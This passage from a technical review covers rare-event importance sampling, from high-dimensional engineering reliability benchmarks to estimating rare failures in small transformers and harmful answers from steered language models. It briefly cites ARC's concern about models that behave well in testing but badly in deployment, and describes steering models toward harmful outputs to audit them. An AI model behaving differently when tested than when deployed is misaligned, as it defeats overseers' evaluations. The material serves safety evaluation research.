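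Other researchers learn the subspace from the simulation outputs. In *Sequential Active Learning of Low-Dimensional Model Representations for Reliability Analysis*, Ehre, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) fit a fast polynomial approximation of the model along a few directions. They choose new simulations to reduce the combined error in the directions and the polynomial, and test the method on problems with up to 869 inputs. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) also proposes a sequential approach for computationally demanding models with many inputs.

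## A flat failure boundary in growing dimension: where cross-entropy fitting breaks down

A common test of these methods is a problem whose answer is the same for any number of inputs. It has d independent standard Gaussian inputs and the limit-state function

g(x) = β − (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d

The scaled sum is a standard Gaussian variable, so p is the probability that it exceeds β. For β = 3.5, p = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. The failure boundary is a flat surface at distance β from the origin, and whether a sample fails depends only on its position along the direction perpendicular to that surface. Any loss of accuracy as d grows therefore comes from the algorithm, which has to find that direction.

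Uribe and colleagues compared three versions of the cross-entropy method on this problem, with 250, 1,000 and 2,500 samples per round. The standard and smoothed versions fit a Gaussian to all d inputs and became less accurate as d increased, although larger samples helped. The version with a failure-informed subspace kept one direction and stayed accurate throughout. In further runs with 2, 358 and 1,000 inputs, this version's coefficient of variation (CV) did not depend on d or p, for p from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁰.

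The benchmark favours the subspace version because the gradient of g is the same everywhere, so a single gradient gives the direction exactly. But it shows how badly a full fit can fail. El Masri and colleagues used the same problem with β = 3, where p = 1.35 × 10⁻³, and allowed each method about 8,000 evaluations per run. With only 30 inputs, the average estimate over 100 runs was 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the standard version and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the smoothed one. Plain sampling with 8,000 draws would have been right on average, with a CV of 30%.

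### Fitting: too many covariances for the sample

A full Gaussian fit for the steel plate has 378,884 parameters, of which 378,015 belong to the covariance matrix. El Masri and colleagues tested whether fitting the covariance was the problem by supplying the algorithm with either the correct covariance or the correct mean. When it had to fit only the mean, the estimates stayed accurate up to 60 inputs, the most they tried in this comparison. Accuracy still declined with dimension when it had to fit only the covariance, though it declined less if the algorithm fitted covariances for only three quarters of the inputs.

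Random matrix theory explains why. Suppose there are d inputs, the true variance is 1 in every direction, and we estimate the covariance matrix from k equally weighted samples. The estimated variances then range across directions from about (1 − √(d/k))² to (1 + √(d/k))². A round of 1,000 samples with an elite fraction of 0.1 gives k = 100. With 30 inputs, the smallest estimated variance is about 0.2. A failure two standard deviations out in that direction is about 4.5 standard deviations out under the fitted proposal, which will almost never produce it. The next round then fits a Gaussian to samples that are already too narrow. With 100 inputs, the smallest estimated variance is zero.

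Unequal weights make this worse. In 869 dimensions, a typical sample's squared distance from the origin is about 869. If one sample carries 5% of the total weight, it alone raises the estimated variance in its direction to more than 40, when the true value is 1. Beh, Morio and Simatos analyse this kind of breakdown in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025). A phase transition is an abrupt change in behaviour, and El Masri and colleagues also describe the collapse of the estimated covariance as very sudden.

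Changing the settings does not solve the problem. El Masri and colleagues found that averaging each new fit with the previous one could make the algorithm stop within ten rounds, but the resulting estimates were often below 10⁻¹⁰.

### Weights: small errors multiply

Importance weights can degenerate even when the covariance is exactly right. Suppose the nominal distribution of one input has mean 0 and variance 1, and the proposal has mean δ and the same variance. The importance weight is exp(δ²/2 − δx), and the average of its square under the proposal is exp(δ²). For independent inputs the weights multiply, so the same error in d inputs gives a second moment of

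exp(dδ²)

A mean estimated from 100 elite samples typically has an error of δ = 0.1. The second moment is then exp(0.01d), which is about 2.7 for d = 100, 5,900 for d = 869 and 6 × 10¹⁷ for d = 4,096.

In the benchmark with β = 3.5, a proposal centred on the boundary and correct in every other direction needs about 400 draws to reach a CV of 10%. If its centre is off by 0.1 in each of d directions that do not affect failure, the number of draws rises to about 1,200 for d = 100 and 2.9 million for d = 869. Plain sampling needs 430,000, so at d = 869 these small errors cancel the entire benefit of importance sampling, even though half the proposal's draws still land in the failure region.

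With k elite samples, the typical error is δ = 1/√k and the second moment is about exp(d/k). The second moment therefore grows exponentially with the dimension d if k is fixed, but stays constant if k grows in proportion to d.

The subspace method avoids these errors by leaving the other directions at their nominal distribution.

### The sample size that a KL divergence requires

The fitting errors and the weight errors both increase the KL divergence from the ideal proposal q⋆ to the actual proposal q. Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2018) that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of this divergence.

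For a failure x, let ℓ(x) = q⋆(x)/q(x), which is the importance weight divided by p. The divergence D is the average of ln ℓ over failures drawn from the nominal distribution. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, restate the theorem in two parts. With N = exp(D + t) samples,

E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√P(ln ℓ > D + t/2)

and with N = exp(D − t) samples,

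P(p̂ ≥ p/2) ≤ exp(−t/2) + 2 P(ln ℓ ≤ D − t/2)

where the probabilities on the right refer to failures drawn from the nominal distribution. The first part says that somewhat more than exp(D) samples are enough. The second says that with somewhat fewer, the estimate will probably be less than half the true value. In plain sampling, ℓ = 1/p for every failure, so exp(D) = 1/p, or about 4,300 for the benchmark.

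"Somewhat" can cover a wide range, because t has to exceed the spread of ln ℓ. With an error of 0.1 in each of 869 directions and an otherwise ideal proposal, D is 4.3 and the standard deviation of ln ℓ is 2.9. Although exp(D) is only 77, a reliable estimate would take thousands of samples. Beh and colleagues replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. They consider a sequence of problems in which the dimension, the failure region and the sample size may all change. The ratio p̂/p converges to 1 if and only if ℓ(x)/N converges to 0 for a failure x drawn from the nominal distribution. They also show that the estimate can stay wrong even as the proposal produces more and more failures, if those failures do not carry most of the failure probability.

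Estimating m parameters from k samples also adds about m/(2k) to the KL divergence, by a standard large-sample approximation. To keep this increase below 1, so that the final sample size grows by no more than a factor of about e, a full Gaussian in 869 dimensions needs about 190,000 elite samples. With an elite fraction of 0.1, that is 1.9 million samples per round, more than four times what plain sampling needs for a CV of 10% on the benchmark. By the same formula, a full Gaussian in a four-dimensional subspace needs about seven elite samples, though the approximation is poor for so few.

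### Why the observed variance can look small

The CV that a tester computes from the samples cannot exceed 100% when all contributions are zero or positive, whatever the true CV is. It reaches 100% only when a single sample provides the entire estimate.

Suppose a proposal is ideal except for a mean error of 0.1 in each of 4,096 directions, and each run draws 10,000 samples. The estimate's true CV is about 8 million. Failures with ℓ above 10,000 account for 96% of the failure probability, but only about 2% of runs would contain one. The other runs would usually underestimate p, with estimates averaging about 4% of the true value, and would lack the samples needed to detect the error.

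This can happen in low dimensions too. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) ran a cross-entropy method repeatedly in an eight-dimensional subspace of a problem with 4,000 random inputs. The reported CV was small in most runs but very large in a few. They attribute this to the thin tail of the fitted Gaussian, which also caused the infinite variance in the one-dimensional example with failure above 4. Just beyond a distant flat boundary, the density of failures falls exponentially, which is eventually much slower than the fitted Gaussian's density falls.

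For a flat boundary, Beh and colleagues show that the estimator's variance is infinite when the variance of the failures perpendicular to the boundary is below one half. At β = 3.5, the failures' variance in that direction is about 0.057. The subspace method's estimator therefore has infinite variance on this benchmark once its Gaussian fits the failures well, even though its published estimates are accurate.

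### Does the cost have to grow exponentially with dimension?

People often say that importance sampling needs a sample that grows exponentially with dimension. For the flat boundary this is not true of the best Gaussian proposal. Its KL divergence from q⋆ is about 0.37 at β = 3.5 whatever the dimension. Beh and colleagues prove that as failures become rarer it approaches

½ ln(2π/e) ≈ 0.42

Since e^0.42 is about 1.5, neither a high dimension nor a small p requires a large sample here. The estimate converges as long as the sample size grows, however slowly, whereas plain sampling needs many more than 1/p draws.

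The difficulty comes from having to learn the proposal. Beh and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the proposal's direction, mean and variance. For β = 3.5, with the correct variance and distance from the origin, the formula gives an increase in divergence of about 0.5 when the direction is 10 degrees off and 5.9 when it is 30 degrees off. The 30-degree error multiplies the critical sample size by about 380.

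In *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes* (2025), Beh, Shadmi and Simatos prove that the learning sample only has to grow polynomially with the dimension d for the final estimate to converge. This holds for the cross-entropy method and for a scheme that adjusts the covariance in only a few directions. For the second scheme, a learning sample that grows faster than d times the number of directions is enough.

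Their proof assumes that p stays above a fixed positive value as the dimension grows. Plain sampling then also works, since it needs about 1/p samples in any dimension. The theorem therefore shows that a learned proposal need not break down in high dimension, but it does not show that the proposal beats plain sampling for very rare failures. Beh and colleagues describe the case where p tends to zero as much harder. Their result for that case covers only the flat boundary and assumes that the best Gaussian is already known. They leave open whether other failure regions allow a similar improvement.

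They also conjecture that when the sample is large enough for both methods to converge, plain sampling may converge faster than even the best Gaussian proposal, because the Gaussian produces such heavy-tailed weights. This applies only to very large samples, so it does not remove the Gaussian's advantage when only a few hundred or a few thousand draws are possible.

Numerical evidence also suggests that dimension alone is not the obstacle. Li and colleagues estimated the probability that a randomly forced wave exceeds a given height, in a model with 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 Gaussian inputs. They used optimisation to find the most probable failure point, then shifted the input Gaussian to that point without changing its covariance. At a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴, 10,000 samples gave a median estimated CV of about 14% at all three dimensions. A proposal with an exponential tail perpendicular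 to the boundary, adjusted for the boundary's curvature, reduced this to less than 1%. Both proposals rely on derivatives of the model to find the right direction, rather than estimating it from random samples.

### Errors inherited from a learned proposal

Most theory of importance sampling treats the proposal as fixed. In practice it comes from an earlier sample and inherits that sample's errors. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, give bounds that include both stages. For n final draws, their general bound on the average error is of order

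n^(−1/2) + A^(1/2)

where A is the average over learning samples of ∫ |q(x) − q_target(x)| dx, the total gap between the learned density q and the density it is meant to match. More final draws reduce only the first term.

They also show that no guarantee of the usual n^(−1/2) rate can hold for all targets at once. For a fixed learning sample size and any number of final draws, they construct a target on which the average error stays above a positive constant that does not depend on the number of draws. Because the target changes with the number of draws, this worst-case result does not rule out the error continuing to fall in any one problem.

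A defensive mixture restores the n^(−1/2) rate under conditions on the tails. Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues mix the learned density with a fixed one that has sufficiently heavy tails. A larger share of the fixed density protects better against a bad fit but wastes more draws when the fit is good, so they shrink the share as the learning sample grows. Their explicit rates are for kernel density estimates, which place a small bump at each point in the learning sample, not for Gaussians fitted by the cross-entropy method.

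If the fixed component is the nominal distribution with a 10% share, the cap of 10 on the weights means that the estimator needs at most about ten times as many draws as plain sampling for the same CV, even if the learned component is useless. On the benchmark, this limit is 4.3 million draws for a CV of 10%. The limit does not depend on dimension, but it is far above the 400 draws that a good proposal needs.

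### One direction without gradients

The one-direction method of El Masri and colleagues, which adjusts the variance only along the fitted mean, avoids the covariance problem without computing gradients. The table compares it with the full fit and with a fit that gives each input its own variance but no covariances. Errors are root-mean-square, relative to the true p of 1.35 × 10⁻³, over 100 runs of about 8,000 evaluations each. Plain sampling with 8,000 draws would have an error of 30%.

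| What the method fits besides the mean | Version | 30 inputs | 100 inputs | 300 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | Standard | 100% | did not converge | did not converge |
| Full covariance | Smoothed | 99% | did not converge | did not converge |
| One variance per input | Standard | 5.8% | 7.4% | 27.6% |
| One variance per input | Smoothed | 5.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| One variance along the mean | Standard | 4.6% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
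| One variance along the mean | Smoothed | 2.6% | 4.6% | 7.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from not fitting covariances, since the standard method already works at 100 inputs when it fits only one variance per input. The choice of direction matters more at 300 inputs, where this version is hardly better than plain sampling.

The one-direction method's error also rises at 300 inputs, because the method still estimates the mean in all d dimensions. The standard version drew 2,700 samples per round and kept 270. By a rough calculation that assumes equal weights, the estimated mean is about 10 degrees off the true direction with 100 inputs and 18 degrees off with 300. The failure-informed subspace does not have this problem on the flat boundary, where the gradient gives the exact direction.

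However, the one-direction method also works when g has no gradient, and El Masri and colleagues give a financial example. As a compromise, Tong and Stadler use first and second derivatives to find the most probable failure point and a subspace around it, then run the cross-entropy method there without further derivatives. Their subspace has no error bound like that of Uribe and colleagues, but a poor choice of subspace affects only the efficiency of the estimate.

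The one-direction method can also stall. El Masri and colleagues describe runs in which the variance shrinks before the mean has reached the failure region, so each update moves the mean less than the last. In other cases the mean gets close, but the proposal has the wrong shape because the variance should have changed along a different direction.

### Failure regions with several parts

The results so far all concern a single failure region. If failure can occur on either side, say when the scaled sum is above 3.5 or below −3.5, the mean of the failure points is at the origin. The line from the origin to the mean is then undefined, and the estimated direction is random noise. El Masri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their argument relies on the variance shrinking along the right direction, and they note that it would increase in this case.

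The subspace method's matrix H still identifies the right direction, because gradients that point in opposite directions contribute equally to it. A single Gaussian can also cover both sides, with a fitted mean of 0 and a variance of about 14. About 35% of its draws fail. Reaching a CV of 10% takes about 1,400 draws, compared with 400 for a one-sided boundary.

A second failure region is more dangerous when it lies in a direction the algorithm has not found. Suppose failure occurs when x₁ > 3.5 or x₂ > 3.5, but the score does not reveal the second region until a sample is almost inside it. The algorithm may then keep only x₁ and centre its proposal at 3.5 in that direction. Since x₂ keeps its nominal distribution, the proposal can still reach the second region, and the estimator remains unbiased. But a run of 400 draws has only a 9% chance of including a sample with x₂ > 3.5. Even then, x₁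 will probably be near 3.5, so the sample gets a weight of about 0.002 and hardly changes the estimate. Nearly every run will produce an estimate of about half the true failure probability, with a computed CV near 10%.

Uribe and colleagues suggest using mixtures of distributions for problems with several failure points, but they do not test this. A mixture can represent several regions only if samples have already fallen in them. Methods based on the most probable failure point have the same difficulty. Tong and Stadler assume that this point is unique, and Li and colleagues call the corresponding assumption hard to verify in high dimension. When they restarted their optimisation of the wave model from different initial guesses, they found other local solutions, all less probable than the main one. These had no effect in the limit of very rare events but contributed when the event was more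 common.

A defensive mixture would eventually find the second region in the example, but slowly. If 10% of its draws come from the nominal distribution, it needs about 130,000 draws in total for a 95% chance that at least one nominal draw lands in that region, whereas plain sampling would need only 13,000.

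## Small transformers with known prompt distributions: sampling over inputs

Wu and Hilton provide the nearest equivalent, for language models, of a benchmark with a known answer. They chose models small enough and prompts simple enough to measure rare failure rates by brute force. Their prompts are random, whereas Angell and colleagues fix the prompt, and a failure means only that the model's next token is a particular target.

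### A benchmark with measurable answers

The models have one, two or four layers and use the transformer architecture, as most language models do. Each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and represents its state at each position with 512 numbers, called activations. It uses the last activations to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. At temperature 0, it outputs the token with the highest logit.

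Wu and Hilton specify eight prompt distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces random English words, and a third produces fragments of Python code ending in a colon. In all eight the prompt has a fixed length and its tokens are independent, so

f(x) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_k(x_k)

The prompts read as gibberish, but their probabilities are exactly computable, which is not true of deployment prompts.

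To obtain reference values, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling has a 48% chance of producing a token of probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, and a 0.7% chance at 10⁻⁷. The reference values are noisy for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ is the top prediction for only about four of the 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a CV of about 48%.

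The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released the study. Its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, acknowledges that single-token failures are unrealistic because a filter could block the token. In the longer term, ARC is interested in models that behave well in testing but badly in deployment. A tester could define a prompt distribution wide enough to give any deployment prompt some tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on prompts drawn from it.

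### Two proposals over prompts

The simpler of the two proposals, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, keeps the tokens independent and changes their probabilities. The gradient of the target's logit gives a linear approximation to how much that logit would change if token v replaced the current token at position i. Averaging this over prompts gives a score sᵢ(v), and the proposal at position i is

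qᵢ(v) = fᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/T) / Zᵢ

Here Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and T is a setting that keeps the proposal closer to the nominal distribution the larger it is. The importance weight follows directly:

w(x) = Z₁ × … × Z_k × exp(−S(x)/T), with S(x) = s₁(x₁) + … + s_k(x_k)

The weight is exact and depends on the prompt only through the number S(x), so two prompts with the same S keep their original relative probability. The proposal changes token probabilities at every position, but it is still a one-dimensional tilt, much like a failure-informed subspace of rank 1.

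Wu and Hilton draw 256 batches of 256 prompts and update the average gradient only between batches, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Unlike the cross-entropy fit, their method needs no failures to start, because it can compute a gradient from any prompt.

Averaging the gradients can lose information, though. ARC gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If each of those tokens is equally likely to be any of 16 characters, the character that would raise the logit in one position depends on the token in the other. Averaged over prompts, all 16 characters score the same, so the tilt does nothing. The cross-entropy method would do no better with proposals that sample tokens independently. Each position is still uniform among the matching prompts, so the best-fitting proposal of this kind is the nominal distribution.

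Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can represent such interactions because it scores the whole prompt by its actual target logit M_t(x):

q(x) = f(x) exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z

Z is a sum over all possible prompts, which is infeasible to compute, so Wu and Hilton sample from q with a Markov chain. Each step picks a random position and uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token that would probably raise the target's logit. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the chain converge to q. They run 32 chains in parallel, discard the first 1,024 steps of each and use the next 2,048.

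The weight is w(x) = Z exp(−M_t(x)/T), and the unknown Z cancels. Weights average 1 under the proposal, so the average of exp(−M_t/T) must be 1/Z, and the estimate becomes a ratio:

p̂ = Σ I(xᵢ) exp(−M_t(xᵢ)/T) / Σ exp(−M_t(xᵢ)/T)

This estimate has some bias, which disappears as the chains get longer. The largest terms in its denominator come from ordinary prompts with a low target logit, so if the chains spend nearly all their time near failures, the denominator will usually be too small and the estimate too high. T therefore has to be low enough for the chains to reach failures but high enough for them to keep returning to ordinary prompts.

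### Recombining activations

Both proposals have to find at least one prompt that produces the target token. ARC points out that this can be infeasible even when the token's probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model output the SHA-256 hash of its input, it would be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, but one could still estimate that output's probability by treating hashes as random.

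Quadratic Logit Decomposition applies this kind of reasoning to the model's last activations:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random prompts and record the 512 activations just before it computes the logits.
2. Whiten them, meaning apply a linear change of coordinates after which every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Choose a direction d for the target token and split each activation vector into a part a along d and a remainder b.
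4. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of the n² combinations for which the target has the highest logit.

The 65,536 prompts yield 4.3 billion synthetic activation vectors, as many as the brute-force measurement used. Sorting the values of a makes counting fast, because for each b, linear inequalities determine which values of a succeed.

Wu and Hilton set d to the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target. If the activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the most probable failure point, which engineers also use to find an important direction. But the steel plate had independent Gaussian inputs by construction, so its kept and discarded coordinates were independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that whitening removes correlation but not dependence, and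 that language-model activations have heavy tails dominated by outliers.

An invented example shows how this inflates the estimate. Let a and b be Gaussian with standard deviation 1 for 99% of prompts and 3 for the other 1%, and let the target win when a is above 6 and b is between −1 and 1. Nearly all values of a above 6 come from the 1% of prompts, where b is also widely spread. Recombination pairs them with values of b that come mostly from the other 99%, which gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the true probability is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. Using more prompts would not correct this error.

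### How the scoring rule affects the ranking

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both proposals over prompts did better than recombination, which did better than a simple baseline that fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The baseline was barely better than guessing the best constant. The independent-token tilt did best on the smaller models and the Markov chain search on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens.

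That ranking depends on how they scored the estimates. They used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting its honest best estimate. The loss depends only on the ratio of truth to estimate, so it treats a tenfold error at 10⁻⁹ like a tenfold error at 10⁻⁵. It is also lopsided: an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinity.

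The methods that search over prompts often find none that produces the target, in which case their estimate and its computed variance are both exactly zero. This may be partly because both methods raise the target's logit, but the model produces the target only if that logit exceeds 48,261 others, some of which may rise with it. The tilt is still unbiased in theory, so if it returns zero in most runs, it must greatly overestimate the probability in a few others.

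To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates x through a fitted curve, ax^c + b, which turns a zero into the positive number b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the reference values, with cross-validation. Parulekar and Liu object that someone testing a real model has no reference values to fit to. The fit also means that a method whose estimates are always 100 times too high is not penalised, because the coefficient a corrects the error. The ranking therefore depends more on how well each method distinguishes rarer tokens from more common ones than on how close its raw estimates are to the reference values.

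Parulekar and Liu rescored the methods without the fit. Their loss for an estimate p̂ of a true probability p is

p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂

The small shift ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates. Apart from the shift, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 penalizes an estimate m times too low the same as one m times too high. They also fixed a bug in the public recombination code, which improved its results, and added their own method, which splits in activation space. The table gives losses averaged over the eight distributions; lower is better.

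| Layers | α | Independent-token tilt | Markov chain search | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The prompt-space methods went from first to last, mainly because their estimates of zero are now scored as zero. The order of the two activation-space methods depends on α. Recombination tends to overestimate, and splitting sometimes underestimates badly. Ignoring the shift, the penalty for an error of a factor of 1,000 is 59 in either direction at α = 1.5. At α = 2, it is 992 for an underestimate and only 5.9 for an overestimate, so a few severe underestimates can outweigh many moderate overestimates. Someone auditing for catastrophic failures might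 reasonably prefer recombination for this reason, but its advantage comes from a bias in the safe direction, not from greater accuracy.

None of these methods is accurate in absolute terms. At α = 1.5, a constant error of about 110-fold would produce an average loss of 17, and one of about 1,300-fold would produce 67. The worst tokens raise these averages, so typical errors are smaller. But in repeated runs on selected tokens, the errors of both activation-space methods varied from token to token with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 powers of ten, or a factor of about four.

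The shift also makes the loss from a zero estimate depend heavily on how rare the token is. With the shift Parulekar and Liu use at α = 1.5 (3.5 × 10⁻¹²), that loss is about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. For tokens that appear 5 to 20 times in the reference sample, always estimating zero would give a loss between 33 and 69. Recombination averaged 95 to 139 on those tokens, so it did worse by this measure. The ranking of the two activation-space methods at α = 1.5 stayed the same when Parulekar and Liu varied the shift over four orders of magnitude, but it changed with token rarity. For tokens with probability above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, recombination had the lower loss on the two-layer model (15 against 89) and the four-layer model (10 against 31).

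### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, works like the subset simulation used as a check in the steel plate example. Its score is the margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so an input counts as a failure when its score reaches zero.

1. Record and whiten the activations of 65,536 random prompts, and fit a probability distribution to them, the activation prior. Parulekar and Liu use an independent Student-t distribution for each coordinate, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.
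2. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activation vectors and compute their margins.
3. Set a threshold that about 40% of them reach, record the exact fraction, and replace the rest with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every vector for 900 steps of a Markov chain that settles into the activation prior restricted to margins above the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

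Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 rounds. Each fraction is positive, so their product is positive. The vectors can also move continuously into regions that none of the 65,536 prompts reached, whereas a search over text has to jump from one prompt to another. The method uses no importance weights, so it needs only samples from f, not a formula for it.

In the ideal case where its Markov chains settle fully, multilevel splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under the activation prior, but the tester wants the probability under the prompts. The two agree only if the prior matches the real activations far out in the tails, where the 65,536 recorded vectors give almost no information. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 tokens from each of three prompt distributions. For hexadecimal strings, a Gaussian prior gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for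 11 of the 12 tokens. The Student-t prior they chose, with five degrees of freedom, gave estimates that low for one token, and a version with even heavier tails did so for none. Allowing the coordinates to take extreme values together also removed the last failure. The choice of prior had little effect on the estimates for the other two distributions, Python fragments and English words.

Such an error would be hard to notice without reference values. When Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 tokens, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the log error. The Markov chains also looked healthy, even in runs whose estimates were far too low. Close agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that the activation prior is right. A failing activation vector also may not correspond to any prompt, so the method can assign probability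 to failures that cannot happen.

The comparison also gave the methods unequal computing time. Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long per token as recombination and three to seven times as long as the searches over prompts. A longer prompt search might have returned fewer zeros.

The mismatch comes from replacing the model's real behaviour with a fitted distribution, not from splitting itself. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids it for a fixed prompt by sampling only from the original model and directing more of the samples to partly written answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

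### Proposals over a few features of the prompt

The independent-token tilt is the closest of these methods to a low-dimensional proposal over prompts, and it did worse than the Markov chain search on the four-layer model under both scoring methods. A subspace with more directions could represent more than an average gradient, but it may need many of them. In the example of two matching tokens, gradients at the failing prompts point in 16 different directions, one for each character, and with a full vocabulary there would be tens of thousands. A low-dimensional proposal would need coordinates in which such a rule is simple, such as a single feature that records whether the two tokens match.

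Templates are one way to supply such coordinates by hand. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) take school mathematics problems with slots for names and numbers, which give about 100,000 variants of each problem. They use the cross-entropy method to find which slot values make larger models fail. Their proposal distribution samples each slot independently, with separate probabilities for each slot's values. In each of ten rounds, the method moves each value's probability towards that value's weighted share among the failing prompts. The final proposal is a defensive mixture that gives the nominal distribution a weight of 10% to 50%.

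The algorithm needed no graded score because failures were common enough to appear in the first rounds. At a failure rate of 0.025%, one of the lowest Kim and colleagues report, 10,000 prompts contain two or three failures on average. If a round contains none, the proposal does not change. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study, so the method has not been tried where failures are one in a million.

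When the nominal distribution made up 10% of the proposal and the number of answers per prompt was largest, the method needed 156 times fewer prompts than plain sampling in the best of 17 combinations, 4.6 times fewer in the median one, and no fewer in the worst. These figures use the sample sizes that turned out best for each combination. In the best case, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, involved a single slot value, 35, which the model repeatedly multiplied incorrectly.

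Much of that concentration came from the definition of failure. Kim and colleagues sample several answers to each prompt and count a failure only if the majority vote is wrong, which filters out occasional mistakes. On the template with the 156-fold saving, reducing the vote from 16 answers to four cut the saving to 1.06-fold. Harmful answers are often occasional too. A prompt with a query risk of 1% would almost never fail a majority vote, yet prompts like it may account for most of the harm in deployment. To find them, a proposal over prompt features has to be fitted to verdicts that are nearly always negative.

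## Steered models tuned by cross-entropy: harmful answers to fixed prompts

A tester who needs more answers judged harmful can sample from a model that produces them more often than the one under test. Angell and colleagues make such a model by steering the original. For a fixed prompt, they draw answers from a proposal based on the steered model and reweight the harmful ones. This is the closest published use of cross-entropy importance sampling on language models, but it does not look for a subspace of the inputs. The answers can be any text, and only the proposal is low-dimensional, because three settings determine it.

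### The three settings

Steering strength controls how far the steered copy's activations shift along the chosen direction. At zero, the copy is identical to the original model. A stronger shift makes harmful answers more common, but it also changes the rest of the wording, so the importance weights vary more.

At each step, the proposal draws the next token from the original model with probability α, the mixing share, and from the steered copy otherwise. The switch point t limits steering to the first t tokens, and the original model writes the rest of the answer.

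Let fᵢ be the probability that the original model gives to the i-th token of an answer, given everything before it, and let uᵢ be the steered copy's probability for the same token. The importance weight of the answer is

w(x) = ∏ fᵢ / [αfᵢ + (1 − α)uᵢ], multiplied over the first t tokens

Tokens after the switch cancel out of the weights, like the discarded coordinates in the steel plate problem, and this can make the weights much more stable. Suppose each steered token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.05. Steering 200 tokens would multiply it by about 17,000, while steering only 20 would multiply it by about 2.7. An early switch works well if the opening of an answer largely decides whether the rest is harmful, but it lowers the hit rate if the original model often refuses partway through.

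### Choosing the settings on a tenth of the prompts

Angell and colleagues define a grid of possible combinations φ of the three settings. They use 10% of the prompts, about 31 of 313, to choose one combination for the whole benchmark:

1. For each sample, pick a combination at random, generate an answer with it, and have the judge rate the answer as harmful or not.
2. Weight each harmful answer by f(x)/r(x), where r is the ensemble of randomly chosen proposals.
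3. For every combination φ, compute Σ h(xᵢ) [f(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ)] ln q(xᵢ; φ), where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.
4. Keep the combination with the highest total, and draw new answers from it for the final estimates.

The total in step 3 is the weighted likelihood that the classical cross-entropy method maximises, with the judge's verdict as the failure indicator. The tester uses the same answers to score every combination. For each new steering strength, the tester runs the existing texts through the steered model once to get its token probabilities. The effects of α and t can then be calculated arithmetically.

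Unlike the classical algorithm, this search needs only one round and no thresholds, because some of the steered versions already fail often. But the tester must already know a suitable steering direction, because the search changes only how far and for how long the proposal moves along it. The estimator in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does use a sequence of thresholds. Like subset simulation, it chooses them on a graded score as it runs and multiplies conditional probabilities.

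A few failures are enough to choose the settings because there are only three. Fitting m parameters to k equally weighted failures adds approximately m/(2k) to the KL divergence, so fitting the three settings to ten failures adds only about 0.15. But even the best combination in the grid may be far from the ideal proposal q⋆.

For a single prompt with query risk p, the objective can omit the constant factor 1/p without changing which combination is best. When all prompts share one combination, p also differs between them, so summing the objective without that factor weights each prompt by its risk. A prompt with a risk of 10% then counts 1,000 times as much as one with a risk of 10⁻⁴, and the choice depends mostly on prompts whose risk plain sampling could estimate. Dividing each prompt's total by its estimated risk would correct this, although that estimate is noisy for the rarest failures.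 The published objective does not include this correction.

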